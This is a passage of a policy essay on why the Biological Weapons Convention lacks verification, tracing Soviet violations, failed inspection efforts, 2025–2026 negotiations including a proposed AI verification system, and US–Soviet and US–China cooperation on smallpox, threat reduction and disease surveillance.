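A member that suspects another of violating the convention can call for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto an investigation by the Council.

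The treaty has no inspectors and does not require members to declare their laboratories. It does not mention research, because early work on a defence can look the same as early work on a weapon. Article I does not mention use either, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned, but the members agreed in 1996 that the Convention also covers it. Since the late 1980s, members have exchanged annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their laboratories and laws, but many send none and nobody checks the reports that are sent. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the result "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

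### Why the negotiators accepted a treaty without inspections

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more and would be slower to give up. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. His advisers considered the weapons unpredictable and thought a country with nuclear arms did not need them.

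Britain's draft treaty would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union, which generally resisted foreign inspectors in arms control, wanted complaints to go to the Security Council, and the final treaty largely followed the Soviet position. The United States accepted this because it had already given up its own biological weapons and believed that a country that cheated would gain little military advantage.

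For the United States, then, the treaty was close to demonstrated cooperation, since Nixon had already renounced biological weapons for his own reasons. But Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of the main Soviet biological weapons organisation, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the American renunciation was a lie. They also valued the weapons much more highly than Nixon's advisers did.

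### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet government founded that organisation, Biopreparat, in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian agency for medicines and vaccines. Its institutes did some civilian work, which gave them a reason to own fermenters and high-containment laboratories, but they also developed weapons and kept factories ready for wartime production. The whole programme, which also included army laboratories and several ministries, employed tens of thousands of people.

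Western intelligence agencies suspected a programme but badly underestimated its size. Their assessment changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Alibek left for the United States three years later.

In April 1979 an accident caused an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax does occur in livestock, and several American scientists found this account plausible when Soviet doctors presented it to them in 1988.

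The truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, then led a team that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

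Establishing the source had therefore taken about fifteen years, a change of regime and access to the city. The map alone could not prove a violation, because a laboratory that worked only on vaccines could also have had an accident. The evidence of the laboratory's purpose came from people who had worked in the programme.

### The trilateral process

American and British leaders privately raised the specifics of Pasechnik's account with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1990. The three governments then arranged visits to each other's sites. After the Soviet Union broke up, Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty and ordered it to end.

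Russia, Britain and the United States set more formal terms for the visits in a joint statement in September 1992. Each side could visit any non-military biological site at any time to resolve doubts, with unrestricted access. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Visits to Russian sites would come first, followed by comparable visits to American and British sites. The statement left the rules for military laboratories to a working group.

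| Date | Visitors | Places visited |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Four Biopreparat institutes, at Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Three American military sites (Fort Detrick, Dugway and Pine Bluff) and a vaccine laboratory in Pennsylvania |
| October 1993 to January 1994 | American and British | Non-military Russian sites, including Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk |
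| Early 1994 | Russian | American and British sites, including a Pfizer plant at Vigo, Indiana, and Evans Medical near Liverpool |

David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in the visits and described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At Obolensk in 1991, the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories and claimed that quarantine rules required it. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they worked on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials passed off test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects.

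Experts who knew what to ask could learn a good deal in a few days, even from hosts who were lying. The visitors saw equipment that did not fit their hosts' explanations and heard staff disagree with their superiors. But Pasechnik's information guided them, and without it they might have accepted more of the cover stories.

The later visits had a different weakness, in that a plant's buildings could show its past purpose but not whether anybody still intended to use it that way. At Pokrov, which officially made animal vaccines, the team found production capacity and hardened buildings that seemed better suited to wartime use, but the Russian hosts would not give a full history.

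The Soviet visit to the United States in December 1991 shows that an inspection achieves little if the government sending the inspectors does not want a reassuring answer. Alibek writes that he saw no sign of an American weapons programme, but that Soviet officials still produced a report claiming one existed.

Disputes over reciprocity followed from the same difference in outlook. The American and British governments saw the visits as a way to clear up a known Soviet violation, while the Russian government wanted all three countries treated as equally open to suspicion. The US Army had built the Vigo plant during the Second World War to make biological weapons, and Pfizer later made antibiotics there. Russian visitors claimed that the plant still had military potential. American drug companies that had nothing to do with the Soviet programme had foreign officials examining their factories.

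The American, British and Russian governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the American and British teams never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories, at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg. By about 1996 the process had stopped, although nobody formally ended it. Kelly says it failed mainly because Russia would not account fully for its past and current work and because the visitors could not get into the military sites. Laboratory aid to former Soviet scientists later gave outsiders access to some of the civilian institutes.

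Three governments got further inside suspect laboratories than the full membership of the treaty ever has, but this does not show that a small group can succeed at inspection simply because it is small. The three had help from a senior defector, and Russia was weak, short of money and led by a president who was willing to admit to Soviet wrongdoing. No comparable conditions exist between the United States and China.

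### The inspection protocol of 1995 to 2001

While the trilateral visits were failing, the wider membership tried to add inspections to the treaty. Government experts studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and judged that some of them could help if used together. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

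The protocol would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, among other sites. A new international organisation would have visited a random selection of declared sites, mainly to encourage accurate declarations. If a state suspected a violation, it could have asked for an investigation of a particular site or outbreak. The host state could have covered equipment or limited access to protect secrets, provided it tried to answer the inspectors' concerns in other ways.

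In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States would not accept the text, and that redrafting could not save it. The government of President George W. Bush had three main objections:

- Visits would not reveal a hidden programme, because a cheat could leave a site off its declaration or clean it up before inspectors arrived.
- Inspectors could learn about weaknesses in American biodefence, or take commercial secrets from the world's largest biotechnology industry.
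- Some states wanted to use the protocol to weaken controls on the export of sensitive equipment.

Supporters of the protocol, including the members of the European Union, agreed that it would not catch every violation. They argued that it would still make cheating harder, because a violator would have to keep its false declarations consistent for years while facing a risk of visits and challenges. They also pointed out that the host country could control access during a visit. Some added that the United States was criticizing the visits as weak after its own negotiators had helped to weaken them.

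The worry about biodefence became easier to understand in September 2001, when Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in The New York Times that the United States had run several secret biodefence projects. In one, the government had built a small plant from commercially available parts to see whether a terrorist could do so. The government considered the projects defensive and legal, but a foreign inspector could reasonably have asked for proof, and American officials would then have had to reveal secrets or look guilty.

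That December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate on the last day of a review conference, and the meeting adjourned for a year. The United States received most of the blame, but the protocol might have failed even without American opposition. China and Iran were among the states pressing for looser export controls, and Russia wanted lists and quantity limits that many Western states feared would create loopholes in the general purpose criterion.

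Much of the dispute was about the standard that inspections had to meet. Kelly's account supports the American view if inspections must have a high chance of catching a secret programme, because determined hosts hid a great deal from informed visitors. But the same visits support the protocol if the aim is to make deception harder and find questions worth pursuing. The lies told at Koltsovo and Leningrad were useful evidence that the visitors could only have obtained on site.

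### Why laboratories are harder to inspect than missiles

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate. A missile has a known size, so they could ignore any vehicle or container too small to hold one. The two countries could also count each other's launch sites by satellite. Having more missiles than the treaty allowed was itself a violation.

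Biological inspectors have no equivalent number. Fluegel explains that because biology is dual-use, an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. An undeclared missile is usually evidence of a violation, but a fermenter is not. Small stocks are also easy to hide or destroy, and a state that has kept the organism can grow more.

The scale of legitimate biology also makes violations harder to identify. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that could support a weapons programme, and two of them do. If inspectors raise an alarm at 90% of the guilty sites and mistakenly at 5% of the innocent ones, they will on average flag 1.8 guilty sites and 49.9 innocent ones, so only about 3.5% of the alarms will be correct. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever violations are rare and innocent sites sometimes look suspicious.

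Better detection alone hardly changes the result. Even if inspectors caught every guilty site, fewer than 4% of their alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate at innocent sites from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of correct alarms to about 27%. The rest would still amount to false accusations, possibly against a rival power.

Iraq shows that inspection can work under exceptional conditions. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had much wider powers than the protocol would have given anyone. Iraq told them that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, but trade records showed that the country had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior official defected in August. Getting these admissions took four years,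 even though Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and no one could impose such terms on the United States or China.

### A new working group and old accusations

For two decades after 2001, the members discussed national laws, science and assistance but avoided negotiating about verification. They returned to it in 2022, when trust was low. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine in February, accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories and called a formal consultation under Article V. Delegations from 89 countries attended in September, according to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), which follows the American account. The United States and Ukraine presented evidence that the laboratories did peaceful public health work.

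Russia then took its complaint to the Security Council and asked for an investigation. In November only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The treaty's complaint procedure had led to a public dispute but no inspection. Russia did not consider the matter settled, and the United States had another reason to regard accusations about biological weapons as disinformation.

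A review conference nevertheless adopted a final document that December. GCSP's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a brief from a Geneva research centre, explains that the allegations prevented agreement on the usual review of each article. But the members agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the treaty and gave it seven subjects, including verification, national laws, scientific advances and help for poorer countries.

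The group works by consensus, so one state can block the whole package. It had 60 days of negotiation spread over four years and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group missed this target. The annual meeting of members, scheduled for three days from the following Monday, lasted only one. According to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years, and none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave Russia explicit support.

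### President Trump's proposal for AI verification

President Trump had told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because American officials had avoided commitments on verification for more than twenty years. Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant", and urged the other members to treat it as a political opening even if the technology could not do what Trump suggested.

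The proposal remained vague. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the chemical and biological disarmament blog The Trench, points out that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and that the White House published no plan. The United States also did not submit a paper to the working group in December. Instead, it held a lunchtime event where Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, described what AI might do.

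DiNanno suggested using AI to help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, detect incidents early and improve the screening of DNA orders. Most of these uses would help countries carry out the treaty at home. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph but, as The Trench observes, did not connect it to AI. The speakers also avoided a question about how anyone would establish that an AI verification system worked.

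Researchers have begun to test narrower tools. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a project at two Hamburg universities that uses AI to monitor industrial production. The model learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain and looks for changes that could mean someone has substituted a harmful one. The system is also meant to protect a company's process secrets, which would address one of the objections from 2001. The project is at an early stage, and the system would work only where a state had agreed to put sensors in a plant.

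A second project applies a method from nuclear inspections. King's College London and VERTIC, a British organisation that studies verification, mapped the routes a state could take from obtaining an agent to having a weapon. They then asked what signs each step would leave and which monitoring measures would detect them. They tested the method on the annual reports that members already exchange and found important gaps. This is more useful to negotiators than a general promise about AI, because they can compare the confidence a measure would give with its cost and intrusiveness.

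AI could help inspectors compare shipping records, publications and production data, and it might reduce false alarms, but inspectors still could not see inside a building that a government had closed to them. A state would also have to trust the people who trained the system and chose its data. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept the other's AI model as a judge of its military laboratories.

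### The negotiations in 2026

The working group met again in February and August 2026. Its draft report proposes that the next review conference, due in 2027, create one body for scientific advice and another for international assistance. It would also set up a further working group on compliance and verification. CBW Events reported a clear consensus in February for this group, so the members largely agree that they should discuss inspections, but they have not agreed to any.

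States disagree about what such talks should cover. The United States wanted to focus on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Other states wanted to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include Article X, so that rich countries would also have to show they were sharing technology. States also disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. In August the United States questioned the wording on that point, while India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all states.

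China and Russia have both called for a legally binding protocol with verification. They risk little by taking this position while the United States opposes such a protocol, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept at their own laboratories. Russia has also pressed for countries to declare their military laboratories abroad, which is aimed mainly at the United States. The Washington Times (2025) reported American officials' concerns about Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents with possible military uses.

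A dispute over the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines shows how easily these suspicions, or simple rivalry, can affect even modest subjects that do not involve inspections. The guidelines are voluntary principles for scientists, which Chinese and American academics helped to write. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. China replied that an earlier draft had "endorsed" the guidelines and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

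By the end of the August meeting, negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, either formally or in informal talks, up from about 75% in February. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional, so if the whole report fails, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted. The remaining text also includes some of the hardest questions, such as how much power a single objector should have over the new bodies. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds export controls to these hard questions, since some states see them as a barrier to development and others as their right.

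The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 and the annual meeting for 14–16 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was still optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned that if the 2027 conference only starts a process instead of putting measures into effect, members may have to wait until the following conference, in 2032.

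Some delegates have privately wondered whether to move the work elsewhere. CBW Events suggests that the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious place for investigations of alleged use, since it has no equivalent of Article X to bargain over. The UN Secretary-General can already send experts to investigate an alleged attack under a 1987 arrangement that does not depend on the Convention. But that arrangement is now in dispute too. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reported that Russia and 17 other states called for a review of it in October 2026.

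China was one of the 17. According to *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, China has nominated experts and laboratories for the arrangement and led tests of laboratories' skills in 2022 and 2024. The rules have barely changed since 1990, so there is a technical case for updating them. A review could also let governments make investigations harder to start, and the value of this one would depend on what the 18 states want to change.

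### Working through the treaty or outside it

The strongest reason to work through the treaty is that nearly every government belongs to it. A bilateral understanding would not bind DNA suppliers in third countries, whereas Article IV already obliges members to stop people on their territory from making biological weapons. Members could agree on what this duty requires for AI and synthetic DNA without writing a new treaty. Smaller states might also accept a standard they helped write more readily than one set by two powers.

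Going around the treaty also carries a diplomatic risk. If the two largest biotechnology powers put their effort into a private arrangement, the other members may find it harder to get either of them to compromise in Geneva. Fluegel feared in December 2025 that slow talks could lead Washington to try other disarmament forums or lose interest in verification altogether.

However, the treaty's procedures give much power to governments with little interest in a US–China understanding. A rule on DNA orders could be held up until disputes over sanctions, Article X or Ukrainian laboratories are settled. The dispute over the Tianjin guidelines supports ChinaTalk's advice to keep DNA screening separate from the Convention. The next review conferences are also years apart, in 2027 and 2032, while AI models change every few months.

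A bilateral effort would have fewer parties to satisfy, but that might not be enough to make inspections work. The trilateral process needed the consent of only its three members, and it still failed once the visits raised questions about military laboratories and equal treatment. A US–China agreement to inspect each other's biodefence sites would probably fail for the same reasons. The two countries could exchange information about how they regulate private DNA suppliers or test AI models without opening their laboratories.

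Bilateral talks can complement the treaty. Lewis calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality", and the record since 1995 gives good reason to doubt one that depends on inspections. The United States and China could instead agree on a few domestic safeguards between themselves, then describe them in the annual reports that treaty members already exchange, which include a form for national laws and regulations. Neither country would need a new protocol or anyone's permission to report the safeguards this way, and other countries could copy them.

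## Joint work on disease between rival states

Scientists from rival states have often worked together against disease, even though governments could not agree on how to inspect each other's laboratories. They sometimes worked in those same laboratories. The main cases are the eradication of smallpox, American aid to former Soviet weapons institutes, and US–China cooperation on disease control.

### Smallpox

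In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox within a decade. Its most common form killed about a third of those who caught it. In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, the historian Manela finds both practical and political motives for the proposal. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. The Soviet Union had also just returned to the WHO after a ten-year absence and wanted to take the initiative in a field that the United States dominated. It promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

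The United States, the WHO's largest donor, was funding a malaria campaign and showed little interest in smallpox. For several years the smallpox programme had $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff. Yet according to Origins, a history magazine, the share of the world's people living where smallpox was endemic fell from 59% to 31% between 1959 and 1966. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, argue that the worldwide programme took shape in these years, before the better-known American phase.

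By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT. Smallpox looked like a better target, since it has no animal host and nearly everyone who catches it shows symptoms. President Lyndon Johnson also wanted a cheap, uncontroversial way to show goodwill while the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation. In May 1965 he committed the United States to ending smallpox by 1975. Johnson spoke of rising above the Cold War, but his officials told anti-communists at home that healthier countries would be less likely to turn communist. *Smallpox Eradication*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, also treats superpower rivalry as a major reason for the joint effort.

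The WHO's members approved a larger smallpox eradication programme by only two votes. It began in 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. The table draws on Manela and on *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the WHO's history of the campaign.

| Contribution | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded value of cash and goods, 1967–1979 | $25.0 million | $8.8 million |
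| Vaccine given directly to other countries, 1958–1979 | 190 million doses | 1,400 million doses |
| Vaccine given through the WHO, 1967–1984 | 2.4 million doses | 298 million doses |

The dollar figures understate the Soviet share. Donors valued their own vaccine, at an average of $17 per thousand doses, while production in industrialised countries cost roughly $30–40. At those costs, the Soviet Union's nearly 1.7 billion doses would have been worth $51–68 million, although it gave some of them before 1967. The United States supplied most of what the programme needed in western and central Africa, including vaccine and vehicles.

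Soviet officials had wanted a Russian to lead the smallpox eradication campaign. Henderson recalled that the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, later told him they had checked him out and would support him fully. Henderson publicly credited the Soviet Union with the idea for the campaign and settled problems with the quality of its vaccine in private. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of field specimens. Henderson remembered only one real failure, when a Soviet co-author refused to let the final report quote the dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela thinks relations were more fragile than Henderson's account suggests.

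Manela argues that the collaboration was possible because political leaders approved it and then largely ignored it. Mid-level officials who shared a scientific training could solve problems without asking a foreign ministry. The director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for example, moved staff and money into Bangladesh with few questions from his superiors. The two governments could also give the WHO credit that neither would have given the other.

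The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. As recently as 1967, it had killed about two million people a year. International contributions to the eradication campaign came to $98 million, and the affected countries spent perhaps $200 million. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other precautions against smallpox, so it saved the equivalent of its $25 million contribution about every two months.

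Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, since a single infected country obliged all the others to keep vaccinating. It was also unusually easy to verify. Twenty-two international commissions visited 63 countries, beginning in 1973, to confirm that the disease was gone. Indonesian officials told the visitors that they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most later hosts followed that example. Unlike weapons inspectors in Russia, the commissions dealt with governments that wanted outsiders to believe them and with something hard to hide, because smallpox spreads and leaves scars.

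### The smallpox weapon

The Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon while it was supplying vaccine. Atlas and Clover consider this beyond question in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare*, their commentary on an outbreak that killed three people in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan. Soviet officials did not report the outbreak to the WHO. Another researcher, Alan Zelicoff, had linked it to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Atlas and Clover thought his analysis raised troubling questions but wanted the source investigated further.

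The size of the smallpox programme is less certain than its existence. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, claimed that the Soviet Union had stockpiled some 20 tons of the agent, according to The Independent. Nobody outside Russia can check that figure against official records. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the documents remain classified and that most public knowledge comes from former Biopreparat staff, who had no access to the highest-level decisions.

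More than a decade of joint work on smallpox did not reveal that the Soviet Union had made the virus into a weapon. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Sandakhchiev recalls that the Moscow and Atlanta laboratories collaborated while each country suspected the other of weapons research. He also claims there were many technical reasons to consider smallpox a minor weapons threat. He was not a neutral judge, because he directed the institute at Koltsovo where visitors in 1991 heard conflicting accounts of smallpox work.

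Eradication made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating and each new generation grew up without immunity. The American officials who worked with Venediktov were right to trust him about vaccine, but they would have been wrong to infer anything about the Soviet army from his reliability. The case offers some encouragement for narrow cooperation on AI-enabled misuse, because the health campaign succeeded even though one of its two main sponsors was gravely violating a treaty. It also means that a Chinese or American health agency's good record would be poor evidence about its country's military laboratories.

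### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States could pay for access to places it had never been able to inspect. Harahan's official history, *With Courage and Persistence*, describes the Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme, which Congress created in 1991 to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. One fear was that scientists who had lost their salaries would sell their skills to another government or a terrorist group.

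In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, such as vaccine research, usually with foreign partners. The centre paid the scientists directly so that their institutes could not divert the salaries, and its staff had the right to visit the laboratories and audit the accounts.

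The largest dismantling project was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. War on the Rocks cites a common estimate that the plant could have produced up to 300 metric tons of anthrax in about ten months. According to the Belfer Center, it stood ready to do so if war broke out with the United States. Kazakhstan inherited the plant at independence and did not want it. In 1995 its government let in an American team led by the diplomat Andrew Weber. The plant's managers resisted at first, but the team eventually saw the production equipment and the chambers for testing weapons.

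American-funded contractors then took the plant apart in phases. NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center* records that the US Department of Defense dismantled two former production buildings in 2006. As part of the same project, the department trained about 450 people in subjects such as epidemiology and laboratory safety, and provided vehicles and computers. In a joint research project, scientists mapped where anthrax occurred across Kazakhstan.

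The sums were small by military standards. NTI's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview* reports $35 million in US assistance for safer laboratories, secure central stores of dangerous organisms and the removal of weapons equipment, and $103 million for a new laboratory. Under a 2001 agreement with Uzbekistan, CTR could spend up to $6 million on Vozrozhdeniye Island, the former Soviet test site in the Aral Sea, to destroy anthrax spores in burial pits and dismantle the laboratories. NTI notes that the law did not allow CTR to pay for economic conversion, such as building a business to replace a demolished weapons complex.

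### What the grants revealed

Joint research projects gave outsiders a different kind of knowledge from the trilateral visits of the early 1990s, because they could last for years, while the visits lasted days and gave hosts time to prepare. Foreign partners came back repeatedly, got to know junior staff and could see whether a laboratory was doing the work it had described. Through such contacts, American officials learned in the 1990s that Iranian delegations were trying to recruit Russian biologists, which an inspection of equipment would probably not have revealed. The officials offered more support to institutes that turned the Iranians away.

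Both sides learned about each other's research. Russian scientists published with American colleagues, visited their laboratories and learned their safety practices, so they saw for themselves research that Soviet officials had described as cover for weapons. But someone who had seen a civilian laboratory in Atlanta could not vouch for every American military project, and Americans at Koltsovo knew little about the Russian army's sites.

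Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that Russia's military biological institutes remained closed to outsiders despite the grants, and he thought the government might start a new weapons programme. By then, Russian officials had gone back on President Yeltsin's admission and claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Russia and Kazakhstan differed mainly in political will. Kazakhstan let the Americans destroy its weapons plant because it had no use for it, while Russia accepted money for civilian scientists but kept control of its military laboratories.

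Critics of the programme worried that the grants would keep weapons teams together and free Russian money for secret work. The audits gave some protection against fraud, but they could not show what an institute did with money it saved elsewhere. No one could count the scientists who would have gone to Iran without a grant. The demolition at Stepnogorsk is much firmer evidence of success, since the equipment no longer exists.

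### Russia's withdrawal and its accusations

Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the science centre, and it left in 2015. The centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. A broader agreement that had allowed CTR to operate in Russia expired in 2013. Russia was richer by then, and its officials resented being an aid recipient. Its security services had long suspected that foreign grants were a cover for spying. The withdrawal began well before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so the war over Ukraine did not cause it, although the war made a return much less likely.

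CTR continued elsewhere. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes how it grew from an emergency response into a broader programme to keep weapons from terrorists and hostile states. In biology, the programme built and equipped laboratories, including some in Georgia and Ukraine, that could identify dangerous diseases. Russian officials began to accuse the United States of using these laboratories for weapons research.

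In 2018 a Russian general accused the United States of biological weapons work at the Lugar Center, an American-funded public health laboratory in Georgia. The Georgian government invited foreign experts to visit, but Russia declined to take part. Russia made similar claims about laboratories in Ukraine, which it took to the Biological Weapons Convention's members and the Security Council in 2022. The US Department of Defense said it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites over about two decades and described all of them as peaceful. China's foreign ministry repeated the accusations and demanded that the United States explain its laboratories abroad.

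Russia had strong reasons to make such claims after invading Ukraine, regardless of who had paid for the equipment. But the Pentagon's involvement made them easier to believe, because a defence department is an unusual sponsor for a public health laboratory. Paying through a health ministry or an international body would have removed one reason for suspicion. Openness alone could not settle the matter, because Russia was unwilling to look.

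This gives the United States and China a reason to be careful about who funds joint biosecurity work and what records it leaves. A project that reassures the scientists involved can provide material for an accusation years later, when relations are worse and different officials are in charge.

### China and the United States after SARS

US–China health cooperation expanded after the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease that appeared in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials concealed the scale of the outbreak for months. The disease infected about 8,000 people worldwide and killed nearly 800. Afterwards, the Chinese government invested heavily in disease surveillance and accepted more foreign help. The US CDC, which had worked with Chinese partners since the 1980s, opened an office in Beijing in 2003.

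Much of the joint work was routine. American staff helped China track seasonal and new strains of influenza and supported a programme that trained Chinese epidemiologists to investigate outbreaks. The United States gained earlier warning from a country where new flu strains often appear, and China gained expertise. Because each country had its own reason to want the work, it came close to demonstrated cooperation.

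The benefit was clearest in 2013, when a bird flu called H7N9 began to infect people in eastern China. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequences on the day their government announced the first human cases, so researchers in the United States could start work on a vaccine before any samples arrived. An inspection treaty would not have produced the sequences so quickly, because inspectors must first know there is something to look for.

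The United States and China cooperated abroad during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, though they mostly worked in parallel, each with its own facilities. The United States deployed roughly 3,000 troops, mainly to Liberia, and spent billions of dollars. China sent more than 1,000 medical workers and other specialists, pledged about $120 million and built a 100-bed treatment centre in the Liberian capital. Neither country had to open a sensitive laboratory at home. Both then supported the creation of the Africa CDC, the African Union's disease control agency, which opened in 2017.

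The African agency also shows how such a project can become part of the rivalry. When China offered to build the agency's headquarters, American officials objected, and by 2020 they were warning that China might use the building to gain access to African genetic data. The agency survived and China finished the building, but the two governments no longer treated the agency as a joint project.

### The staff cuts before COVID-19

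By then the American presence in Beijing had shrunk. KFF's *Reuters Examines Changes To CDC, NSC Epidemiology, Pandemic Response Staff Under Trump* summarises a March 2020 Reuters investigation, which found that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 when President Trump took office in January 2017 to about 14. Most of those who left were Chinese employees. The US science and development agencies had also closed their Beijing offices.

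PolitiFact reports that the HIV/AIDS programme lost the most staff, going from one American and ten Chinese employees to none. It also reports that the programme that trained outbreak investigators went from four Americans and ten Chinese to five Chinese and no Americans. The losses in the training programme mattered more for early warning.

One of the lost posts was for an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency. KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China's Disease Control Agency Left Post In July* reports that Linda Quick left in July 2019, after learning that the government would end her position that September. She left during a bitter trade dispute, but the loss of the whole HIV/AIDS team makes the cut look more like a decision about spending priorities than retaliation over tariffs.

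China was also sharing less. In 2013 H7N9 had been the best example of what cooperation could achieve, but in August 2018 The New York Times reported that the Chinese government had withheld samples of the virus from the United States for more than a year, despite repeated requests. The two governments were raising tariffs on each other's goods by the time of the report, though the delay had begun before most of those tariffs.

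Experts disagreed about whether a larger American staff would have made a difference when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the CDC said it first learned of 27 unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019 and denied that the loss of Quick's post had hindered its access to information. Bao-Ping Zhu, one of her predecessors, told Reuters that governments could have moved much faster if someone had been in the job. The Business Standard's *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* reports that other health experts doubted more CDC employees in China would have changed much.

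An American adviser who shared an office with Chinese epidemiologists might have heard rumours of the outbreak days before an official notice. But local officials in Wuhan were withholding information from their own superiors, and an adviser could not have learned from colleagues what they had not been told. Good professional contacts did give the Americans someone to ask. The heads of the two countries' disease agencies spoke by telephone in early January, and the CDC offered to send a team. But the decision belonged to China's political leaders, who did not admit American government experts until February, when two joined a WHO mission.

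### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

The argument over where the pandemic began did more lasting damage than the staff cuts. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. President Trump blamed China for the pandemic and promoted the theory that the virus had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

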